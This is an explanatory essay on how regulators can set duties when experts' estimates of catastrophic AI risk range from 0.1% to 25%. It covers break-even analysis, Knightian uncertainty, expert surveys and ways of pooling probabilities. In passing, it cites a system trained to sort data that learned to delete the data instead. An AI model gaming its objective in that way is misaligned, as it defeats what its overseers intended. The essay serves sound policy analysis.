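# Governing Catastrophic Risk When Experts Disagree About Its Probability

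## What is disputed and what a robust rule would have to do

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. Governments have faced such risks for decades in nuclear power and climate policy, and they now face another in artificial intelligence. Experts often agree that the worst outcome would be terrible but differ a hundredfold or more on how likely it is. Lawmakers still have to decide what companies and agencies must do while experts disagree.

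Suppose a regulator must decide this year what to require of the firms developing a new technology. One expert tells her that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and another, equally well qualified, says 25%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites these figures as the estimates of a sceptical and a worried group of forecasters for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The regulator could wait for more research, but waiting means requiring nothing for now, which is one of the options in dispute. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recognises that delay is attractive because study can turn an unknown probability into a known one. He adds that an agency would need to weigh the costs of delay against its benefits, and that it probably lacks the information to do so, which was its reason for delaying.

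The regulator has to choose a duty, meaning a legally or institutionally binding requirement to act, report, test or refrain. She also has to say which harms count, because writers define catastrophe very differently. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and notes that others stretch it to cover terrorism and accidents at nuclear plants. Two experts with the same view of a technology could give very different probabilities because one is estimating the chance of extinction and the other the chance of a bad accident. The regulator can learn very little from a percentage without a stated threshold of harm and a stated period.

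### Three options and their break-even points

Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units and has probability p if the regulator does nothing. She has three options. She can impose no duty. She can impose a moderate duty, such as testing and reporting, which costs 1 unit and halves p. Or she can ban the technology, which costs 100 units, mostly in lost benefits, and removes the risk.

She can compare the options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability, plus the cost of the measure. With no duty, the expected loss is 1,000p. With the moderate duty, it is 1 + 500p, because the catastrophe is half as likely. With a ban, it is 100, whatever p is.

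A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have the same expected loss. For no duty and the moderate duty:

1,000p = 1 + 500p, so 500p = 1 and p = 0.2%.

For the moderate duty and the ban:

1 + 500p = 100, so 500p = 99 and p = 19.8%.

Below 0.2% the regulator does best to leave the technology alone, above 19.8% she does best to ban it, and the duty has the lowest expected loss everywhere in between. (If the duty did not exist, she would switch from doing nothing to a ban at 10%.)

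| Option | Expected loss | If p = 0.1% | If p = 25% | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1,000p | 1 | 250 | below 0.2% |
| Moderate duty | 1 + 500p | 1.5 | 126 | 0.2% to 19.8% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 | above 19.8% |

The sceptic wants no duty and the worried expert wants a ban, and neither has made an arithmetic error. The duty is the middle option and is best over a nearly hundredfold range of probabilities, but it is neither's first choice. The sceptic has little reason to object to it, since by the sceptic's own estimate the duty is half a unit worse than doing nothing, while a ban is 99 units worse. The worried expert has a stronger objection, because at a probability of 25% the duty is 26 units worse than a ban.

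These figures are illustrative, and in real cases people dispute the costs and effects as much as p. If the duty removed only a tenth of the risk instead of half, it would be best only when p was between 1% and 11%. If a catastrophe cost 5,000 units, the sceptic would favour the duty even with p still at 0.1%, because its expected loss would be 3.5 units, against 5 for doing nothing. If a ban cost more than 126 units, the worried expert would prefer the duty too. Assuming that a ban removes all the risk is generous, since people may evade it or move the work abroad. Costs and effects are also uncertain in climate policy. In a World Bank working paper, *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) count the cost of cutting emissions and the effectiveness of different policies among the things that nobody knows with confidence.

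### What kind of number p is

An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers. This treats probability as frequency, or how often something happens within a class of similar cases. Frequency is a poor guide when the class is tiny, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. A coin tossed exactly once lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair it is, and if it is never tossed, it has no frequency at all. A catastrophe from a new technology raises much the same problem because there are few or no past cases. Frequencies of smaller accidents may help, but only if we assume that large accidents resemble small ones, and experts may well disagree about that too.

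The other reading treats probability as a degree of belief, that is, how strongly a particular person expects something. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to recover such degrees from a person's choices. Suppose that she is indifferent between getting outcome A for certain and taking a gamble that yields B if some event X happens and C if it does not. Then her degree of belief in X is

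P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u measures how good each outcome is for her. The regulator's case fits the formula directly, if her u simply counts units lost. Let A be the ban, a certain loss of 100, let B be the catastrophe and C its absence. If she is indifferent between banning the technology and doing nothing, her degree of belief in catastrophe is (−100 − 0) / (−1,000 − 0), or 10%, which is the break-even probability of those two options. A break-even point is the degree of belief at which a person would stop caring which of two options she got.

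People can have degrees of belief about events that have never happened, which is what the regulator needs, but treating probabilities as degrees of belief barely constrains the experts' estimates. Orthodox Bayesians, who understand probability in this way, require only that a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability and that she revise them by a fixed rule when she gets new evidence. One expert can meet these requirements with an estimate of 0.1% and another with an estimate of 25%. Objective Bayesians also hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person should believe, so if the two experts have the same evidence, at least one of them has probably misjudged it. Objective Bayesians may be right, but the regulator still does not know which expert made the mistake.

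The American economist Frank Knight gave this problem its usual vocabulary in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, generally because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. He also made the less familiar point that the distinction does not affect how people act in a single isolated case, where a person forms an estimate and treats it like any other odds. Measurement helps when there are many cases, because gains in some offset losses in others. Knight thought that hardly anyone faces an isolated case, and the one exception he allowed was a decision that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. A decision about catastrophe closely resembles that exception. If so, the regulator may use an estimate of p as she would any other, but she cannot count on later gains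 to offset a loss.

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Sunstein distinguishes "pure" uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability, from "bounded" uncertainty, where people know only that it lies within a range. The regulator's case is bounded if she trusts her two experts to mark the ends of the range. Knowing the range is sometimes enough to make a decision. In Sunstein's example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The regulator's range of 0.1% to 25% doesn't settle her decision, because it contains both of her break-even points.

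Some people deny that any of this is a special problem. Phillips-Robins, following the economist Milton Friedman, calls deep uncertainty (roughly, Knight's uncertainty) an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. On this view, a policymaker has to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and any choice amounts to an implicit bet on the probabilities, so she should estimate them openly and try to improve the estimate. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal implied probabilities but denies that this removes the uncertainty. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but nobody concludes that the dogs never face uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

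Both have a point. The regulator cannot avoid betting on p, but with three options she does not have to bet on an exact number. If she minimises expected loss and chooses the moderate duty, she commits herself only to the view that p lies between 0.2% and 19.8%, and she can defend that choice without saying whether she thinks p is closer to 1% or 15%. This makes Sunstein's doubt less of a problem for anyone whose estimate falls inside that range. It does not help the regulator if she takes both experts seriously, because both of their estimates fall outside it.

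Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But you know only that between one and four of the six faces have a star, and the single figure 1/3 doesn't show that range. Similarly, an expert's 25% might come from someone who knows the subject thoroughly and thinks the outcome depends on chance, or from someone who has almost no evidence for or against. A regulator might reasonably order a ban in the first case and a research programme in the second.

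Kalra and colleagues define deep uncertainty more broadly than Knight defined uncertainty. On their definition, it exists when the parties to a decision do not know, *or cannot agree on*, the model that describes the future, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. The regulator's situation fits the "cannot agree on" part best, because her two experts have each given her a number and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

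### Three things "robust" can mean

People who design rules for such situations usually say they want the rules to be robust. The word covers at least three demands, and a rule can meet one while failing another.

One requirement is that the rule do tolerably well at every probability in dispute. Kalra and colleagues similarly call for strategies that perform well whatever the future brings. But "tolerably" needs a standard, and the choice of standard can determine which options pass. Suppose the regulator accepts any option whose expected loss is at most 30 units above that of the best option available. Only the moderate duty meets this standard at every probability from 0.1% to 25%. Doing nothing is 150 units worse than a ban at 25%, and a ban is 99 units worse than doing nothing at 0.1%. If she instead requires that the expected loss never exceed 130 units, the duty still passes, with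 126 at worst, but so does the ban, with 100. If she lowers the limit to 110, only the ban passes. Decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret in effect set this standard in different ways, which is why they lead to different choices.

A separate test is whether people who hold different probabilities will accept the rule. Kalra and colleagues contrast two procedures. In the traditional one, the parties agree on assumptions about the future before analysing their options. In the other, they analyse the options under many different assumptions and seek agreement only at the end, on what to do. The sceptic and the worried expert could follow the second procedure without either changing their probability. Each might well accept the duty as a compromise. If a coin toss decided between no duty and a ban, the expected loss, by their own estimates, would be 50.5 for the sceptic and 175 for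 the worried expert. Under the duty, it would be 1.5 and 126. But their choice depends on how each rates the chances of winning outright. The worried expert should hold out for a ban only if it is more than about 83% likely to pass. The sceptic should refuse the duty only if more than 99% sure of defeating a ban, but may well be that sure if the legislature does not want to regulate.

A rule that experts agree on may also fail to reduce the risk. For example, the sceptic would hardly object to a registration form that costs a tenth of a unit to fill in and has no effect on p, and the worried expert might accept it as better than nothing. At p = 25%, the expected loss would be 250.1 units, compared with 250 without the form.

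Finally, a robust rule must stay workable when opinion shifts. The regulator's own estimate might move from 0.1% to 25% in a few years, or back again. If she always picks the option with the lowest expected loss, she goes from no duty to a ban, and firms that invested under the old rule lose what they built. But while her estimate stays between 0.2% and 19.8%, she can leave the moderate duty in place. She should not assume that research will bring the estimates together. Kalra and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the climate may grow as scientists study it in more depth and from more directions. Forecasters can also be too sure of their ranges. Between 1993 and 2010, professional forecasters of the American economy gave 90% confidence intervals for the next year's change in GDP, and the actual figure fell outside them in six of the 18 years, about three times as often as it should have.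 Catastrophes from new technologies lack the long statistical record that GDP has.

Some measures also make themselves harder to revise. Kalra and colleagues give the example of a dike, which can turn out too low or too high if the sea-level forecast is wrong. A dike also encourages people to settle and invest behind it. If the sea then rises further than the planners expected and nobody can raise the dike, the flood reaches people who would otherwise have lived elsewhere.

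## How far experts disagree and what their numbers mean

The regulator's two experts represent real groups of forecasters, and other surveys of AI specialists have also found wide gaps between estimates. But the surveys ask different people about different outcomes over different periods, so their results would vary even if everyone agreed about the technology. The regulator has to work out how much disagreement remains when forecasters answer the same questions, and then whether their estimates are good enough to act on.

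### What the surveys found

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This study had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The researchers listed 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

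Assuming that governments and companies added no new precautions, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts then estimated the same risks assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the risk from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. The panel expected moderate measures to roughly halve these two risks, which weakly supports the assumption that the regulator's moderate duty would also halve risk. The support is weak because Saeri and colleagues left the measures undefined, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

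The 18 risk categories overlap and their outcomes are probably correlated, so it would be a mistake to add their probabilities or treat them as independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The averages also don't show how far the experts differ. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes only the uncertainty in the panel's average. That average would be about 21% whether every expert said 21% or four-fifths said 1% and the rest said 100%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), than about risks like cybercrime.

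AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers how likely a much worse outcome is, namely human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Its latest survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median therefore doubled between the surveys, while the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. People like round numbers, so a shift from 5% to 10% may reflect a fairly small change of opinion.

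In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long attempt to get people who disagreed to persuade each other. Participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", who tend to have training in combining varied information and guarding against common biases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) summarises the results. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less. Although the institute offered money for persuading others, it reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

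The regulator's figures of 0.1% and 25% come from a later study by the institute, which compared a "sceptical" group with a "concerned" one.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | None stated | Median 10% |
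| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Later institute study | Sceptical and concerned groups | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.1% and 25% |

### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the variation between the rows arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "p(doom)", the popular name for these estimates, generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for calculating it. Even careful writers use the terms inconsistently. Lohn describes the concerned group's 25% as the probability of an existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction in another. An essay in Breakthrough Journal discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American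 research institute, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. Someone who thinks that AI might well start one could therefore consistently give a tiny probability of extinction and a large probability of catastrophe.

The threshold can also vary within one survey. At $1 million per life, a million deaths would equal $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold in the Delphi study. An expert who thought mainly about money was therefore judging a much smaller catastrophe than one who thought about deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but estimates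 of 2% and 20% are that far apart, and the regulator would impose the moderate duty at 2% and a ban at 20%.

The period an estimate covers matters almost as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an estimate of about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The two figures can be consistent because the second covers only the death of everyone within ten years.

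The regulator can convert the concerned group's 25% over about 75 years to a five-year figure by assuming that the risk is the same every year, which gives 1.9%. If her costs also covered five years and her break-even points stayed the same, she would choose the moderate duty even on the concerned group's estimate. But people who worry about AI often expect the danger to come soon, so spreading the risk evenly over the century could badly understate what they believe about the next five years.

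Survey answers may also depend on what regulation respondents expect. In the regulator's example, p is the probability of catastrophe if she does nothing, but the AI Impacts question doesn't tell people what to assume about regulation. A researcher who expects strict laws may answer 5% while believing that the risk without them would be 20%. If the regulator used the 5% as her p, she would be counting the benefit of laws she has not yet passed. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related difficulty. Companies make their products controllable partly because customers want that, so it is hard to say what AI development with no safety effort would look like. The Delphi study handles this better than most by asking about two scenarios, although it describes both briefly.

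The wording of a question can change experts' answers substantially, even when the underlying event seems to be the same. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The year given for when every *occupation* could be automated was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

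The estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The Delphi panel consists of people who work on AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, so it may well contain a larger share of worried people than the field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example. Before a talk at Harvard on the subject, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. This version asked about AI development that went "unimpeded", which might have raised the answers by itself.

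None of this explains the disagreement in the tournament, where everyone faced the same question and the same deadline. The two medians still differed by a factor of about eight, and among the AI experts the upper quartile was 48 times the lower. People also disagree about milestones that are much less open to interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

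The institute's later study partly explains why. According to Lohn, the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction swayed the concerned group, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, better measurements of AI systems may not bring the groups to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a recent example of forecasters interpreting the same event in opposite ways. Those who expected early government restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint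 by companies takes the place of government action.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examines whether differences in what experts have read explain their disagreement. Many of the AI experts he surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew the least were also the least worried. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they might not be able to control. A single survey cannot show whether reading about AI's dangers makes experts worry more or whether experts who already worry are more likely to read about them. The tournament suggests that reading and arguing have a limited effect, since its participants did both for months.

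### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates at all. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one will hit. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar cases nor a reliable model, so they rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better justification than that before it restricts what people may do.

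Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of good judgement is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never reports less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one event in 100. On those events, the average difference in their logarithmic scores (the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened) is also of the order of 1/100, so the average difference over all events is of the order of 1/10,000. Each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before a difference that small could be distinguished from random variation in the scores.

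That number is so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different sets of events. If they predicted the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. But nobody is likely to make even 100,000 careful forecasts. Their point therefore holds, and the regulator cannot use a good record on elections and wars to decide which forecaster to believe. This matters because the moderate duty is her best option if the probability is 1%, while doing nothing is best if it is one in a million.

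They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the top of her range. They accept that other biases could push estimates down but leave those out because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for a political argument, but using it to estimate the risk ignores errors that would make the estimates too low.

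Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have never waited for precise numbers. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but Tokson says this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also thinks policymakers should listen when most experts give at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome. His claim that most experts do so was doubtful when he made it, since the median answer to the general AI Impacts question in 2023 was 5%, but it narrowly fits the later survey.

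Tokson's more interesting argument is that people can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Someone has to build an AI system more capable than humans, people have to fail to align it with human interests, and the result has to be extinction. Tokson would estimate a probability for each part and multiply them. Each part has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data, because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

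This makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but small disagreements at each step multiply into a large one. Suppose one expert gives each of the three steps a 10% chance, assuming the previous steps have happened, and another gives each step 63%. The products are 0.1% and 25%. These are the regulator's two estimates, so her experts could end up 250 times apart by differing only about sixfold on each step. The precedents probably cannot settle a sixfold difference. Narayanan and Kapoor mention animal extinctions too, but say they are not evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tokson uses extinctions only for the last step, where they are more relevant, so estimates for the first two steps still depend largely on judgement.

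Tokson is right that imprecision is no reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to do nothing either. They favour policies that fit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The regulator's moderate duty would fail this strict test, because at p = 0 it costs 1 unit and prevents nothing, unless it brought some other benefit worth at least 1 unit, such as fewer ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and their scepticism about forecasts seems to apply to this one too.

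### Whether every choice implies a probability

There is an older argument behind this one, about whether some events have no knowable probability. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. He recognised that people have to act anyway, and that one habit they fall back on is copying the majority in the hope that others know more. A regulator who adopts the median answer from a survey does much the same. Keynes thought such habits were liable to collapse when people know very little about the future.

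Sunstein, who sides with Keynes and Knight, imagines an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. If you agree to play, an observer learns something about you but nothing about the urn. In another example, which Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but acting on it would be odd.

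The other side has a formal argument for using probabilities, known as the Dutch book. Suppose an official will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, and $80 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100 whatever happens. She can rule out such losses only if her prices follow the laws of probability. But the argument assumes that she must always take one side of a bet. If she would buy the first ticket only below $10 and sell it only above $40, and refuses to trade in between, nobody can exploit her in this way, and she doesn't have to settle on one probability.

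Phillips-Robins admits that many people find the assumption far-fetched. Building on Friedman's answer, he replies that people can decline a bet but still have to make decisions, such as whether to join a friend at a restaurant during a Covid-19 outbreak. He grants that people estimate probabilities badly but points out that the intuitions behind precaution suffer from the same biases.

The two sides are largely addressing different questions. Friedman is describing the person who chooses, while Sunstein is asking whether the evidence supports any particular number. A regulator can act as if p were 5% without good evidence that it is closer to 5% than to 1%. Sunstein also concedes that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often at least name a range, while Phillips-Robins wants officials to back up any calculation that depends on tiny probabilities with an argument in words. Both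 would let the regulator use a range of estimates, but Phillips-Robins would have her go on to calculate costs and benefits, and Sunstein doubts that she always has a sound basis for the probabilities this requires.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks part of the trouble comes from asking experts for one number when they have at least two things to report. He would ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. The rest is ignorance, and the three shares add up to 1. *Belief* is the share of evidence in favour. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the share against, so it equals Belief plus ignorance.

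For his die, with one known star, two known blanks and three unknown faces, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn calculates the probability by ignoring the unknown faces and dividing the evidence in favour by all the evidence, which gives 1/3. The same formula puts numbers on two experts who both say 25%, one well informed and the other mostly ignorant:

| Case | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
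|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against it. The sceptics would reach their 0.1% if they had strong evidence against a catastrophe (0.4995), and the concerned group would reach 25% if it had very little (0.0015). The real groups probably differ in Belief as well. Lohn infers from the reasons they gave that the concerned group saw strong evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics saw strong evidence against it. He cannot quantify the strength of either group's evidence, because nobody asked the groups a question that would measure their ignorance.

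Lohn's formula gives a catastrophe a probability of 100% even if an expert has only a tiny amount of evidence for it and none against it, and is otherwise ignorant. Another convention splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, and under it the well-informed expert still says 25%, but the mostly ignorant one says 49.9%. Whether the two experts give the same number therefore depends on how they turn ignorance into probability, and real experts may have no consistent way of doing that. This is a problem for the arithmetic, but it also supports Lohn's advice to ask about ignorance directly.

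He also admits that experts would still be trying to quantify something they cannot know, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility. The methods for combining several experts' answers can also give strange results. But it may be easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true, as with witnesses in court. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, that supports 80% Belief in guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence.

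Suppose the regulator asks Lohn's questions and the mostly ignorant expert in the table answers. Belief is 0.1%, below the point where the moderate duty becomes worthwhile, and Plausibility is 99.7%, far above the point where a ban does. Both of the well-informed expert's answers would have supported a ban. The regulator now knows that the mostly ignorant expert's 25% is based on almost no evidence, but she still can't rule out any of her three options.

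## Reaching one decision from many probabilities

A regulator who cannot tell which expert is right could pool their probabilities, which means combining them into a single figure by a formula, and compare her options as if that figure were her own. But different formulas give very different figures. She could instead leave the probabilities alone and look for a measure that everyone supports, though people sometimes support the same measure for reasons that cannot all be right.

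### Two ways to pool

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the regulator gives them weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, 0.1% and 25% become 12.55%.

Logarithmic pooling works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The regulator raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

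P / (1 − P) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ / (1 − pₙ)]^wₙ.

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptic's odds are about 0.001 and the worried expert's are about 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.0183, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%.

Both figures lie between 0.2% and 19.8%, so the regulator would choose the moderate duty with either. But if the ban cost 60 units instead of 100, the duty and the ban would break even at 11.8%, where 1 + 500p = 60. Her choice would then depend on which formula she used.

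| Formula | Pooled p | Expected loss, no duty | Expected loss, duty | Choice if a ban costs 100 | Choice if a ban costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.55% | 125.5 | 63.75 | Duty | Ban |
| Logarithmic | 1.8% | 17.9 | 10 | Duty | Duty |

The same thing happens for any ban that costs between about 10 and 64 units. Whether the regulator bans the technology depends on how she does the calculation, even though the experts' opinions and what is known about the technology have not changed.

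The formulas give such different results because they treat extreme estimates differently. If the sceptic's estimate dropped from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would barely change, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.18%, low enough for the regulator to impose no duty. If one expert says exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, unless another says exactly 100%. Averaging is more sensitive to a high estimate among low ones. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 99%, the average is 10% and the logarithmic pool is 0.3%.

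Neither formula is clearly better. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is 1.8 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the experts revise their estimates and the regulator then averages them, she gets 18.8% and keeps the duty. If she averages first and then revises, she gets 20.5% and orders a ban. The order should not matter, and with logarithmic pooling she gets 3.2% either way. But the logarithmic total can change when she asks about kinds of catastrophe separately. Say the sceptic splits 0.1% into 0.09% for cyberattacks and 0.01% for engineered diseases, while the worried expert splits 25% into 2.5% and 22.5%. Logarithmic pooling over three outcomes (cyberattack, engineered disease and no catastrophe) gives a total chance of catastrophe of 1.1% instead of 1.8%, although neither expert's total has changed. Averaging gives 12.55% with or without the split.

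With the original costs, the regulator doesn't have to choose between the formulas, because she would pick the moderate duty under both as long as she gave the worried expert between 12% and 79% of the weight.

Both formulas also produce a figure between the highest and lowest estimates, which can be badly wrong when the experts know different things. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without telling anyone what they saw. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 1% of the balls are white. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 1%, because that is the chance that the other person drew one too. If both people answer 1%, any average of their answers is also 1%. But the observer can work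 out that both drew white balls, so the number is certain to be even.

If the two people had heard each other's answers, they would have worked this out too. It is therefore safer to pool the answers of experts who share their evidence than those of experts who answer separately. Months of argument changed few minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, so unshared evidence probably explains little of the dispute about AI. Pooling the participants' answers would avoid the urn problem, but the regulator would still have to pick a formula.

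### Why probabilities and values don't combine

So far the two experts have disagreed only about p. Real people also disagree about how good or bad the outcomes would be. A regulator who wants to represent them might average their probabilities, average their values, and choose the policy with the best expected result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that such a procedure generally rejects some policies that everyone prefers.

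*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) sets out the proof's four conditions in a general form. Each person ranks policies by expected value, using her own probabilities and values. The regulator does the same, using one set of probabilities and one set of values for society. The regulator also follows the Pareto principle, so if everyone prefers one policy to another, she does too. Finally, people's tastes vary enough that, for each person, there is some pair of guaranteed outcomes that only she has a preference between. Under these conditions, everyone whose interests the regulator gives any weight must have the same probabilities. If no two people have the same probabilities, the regulator has to adopt one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

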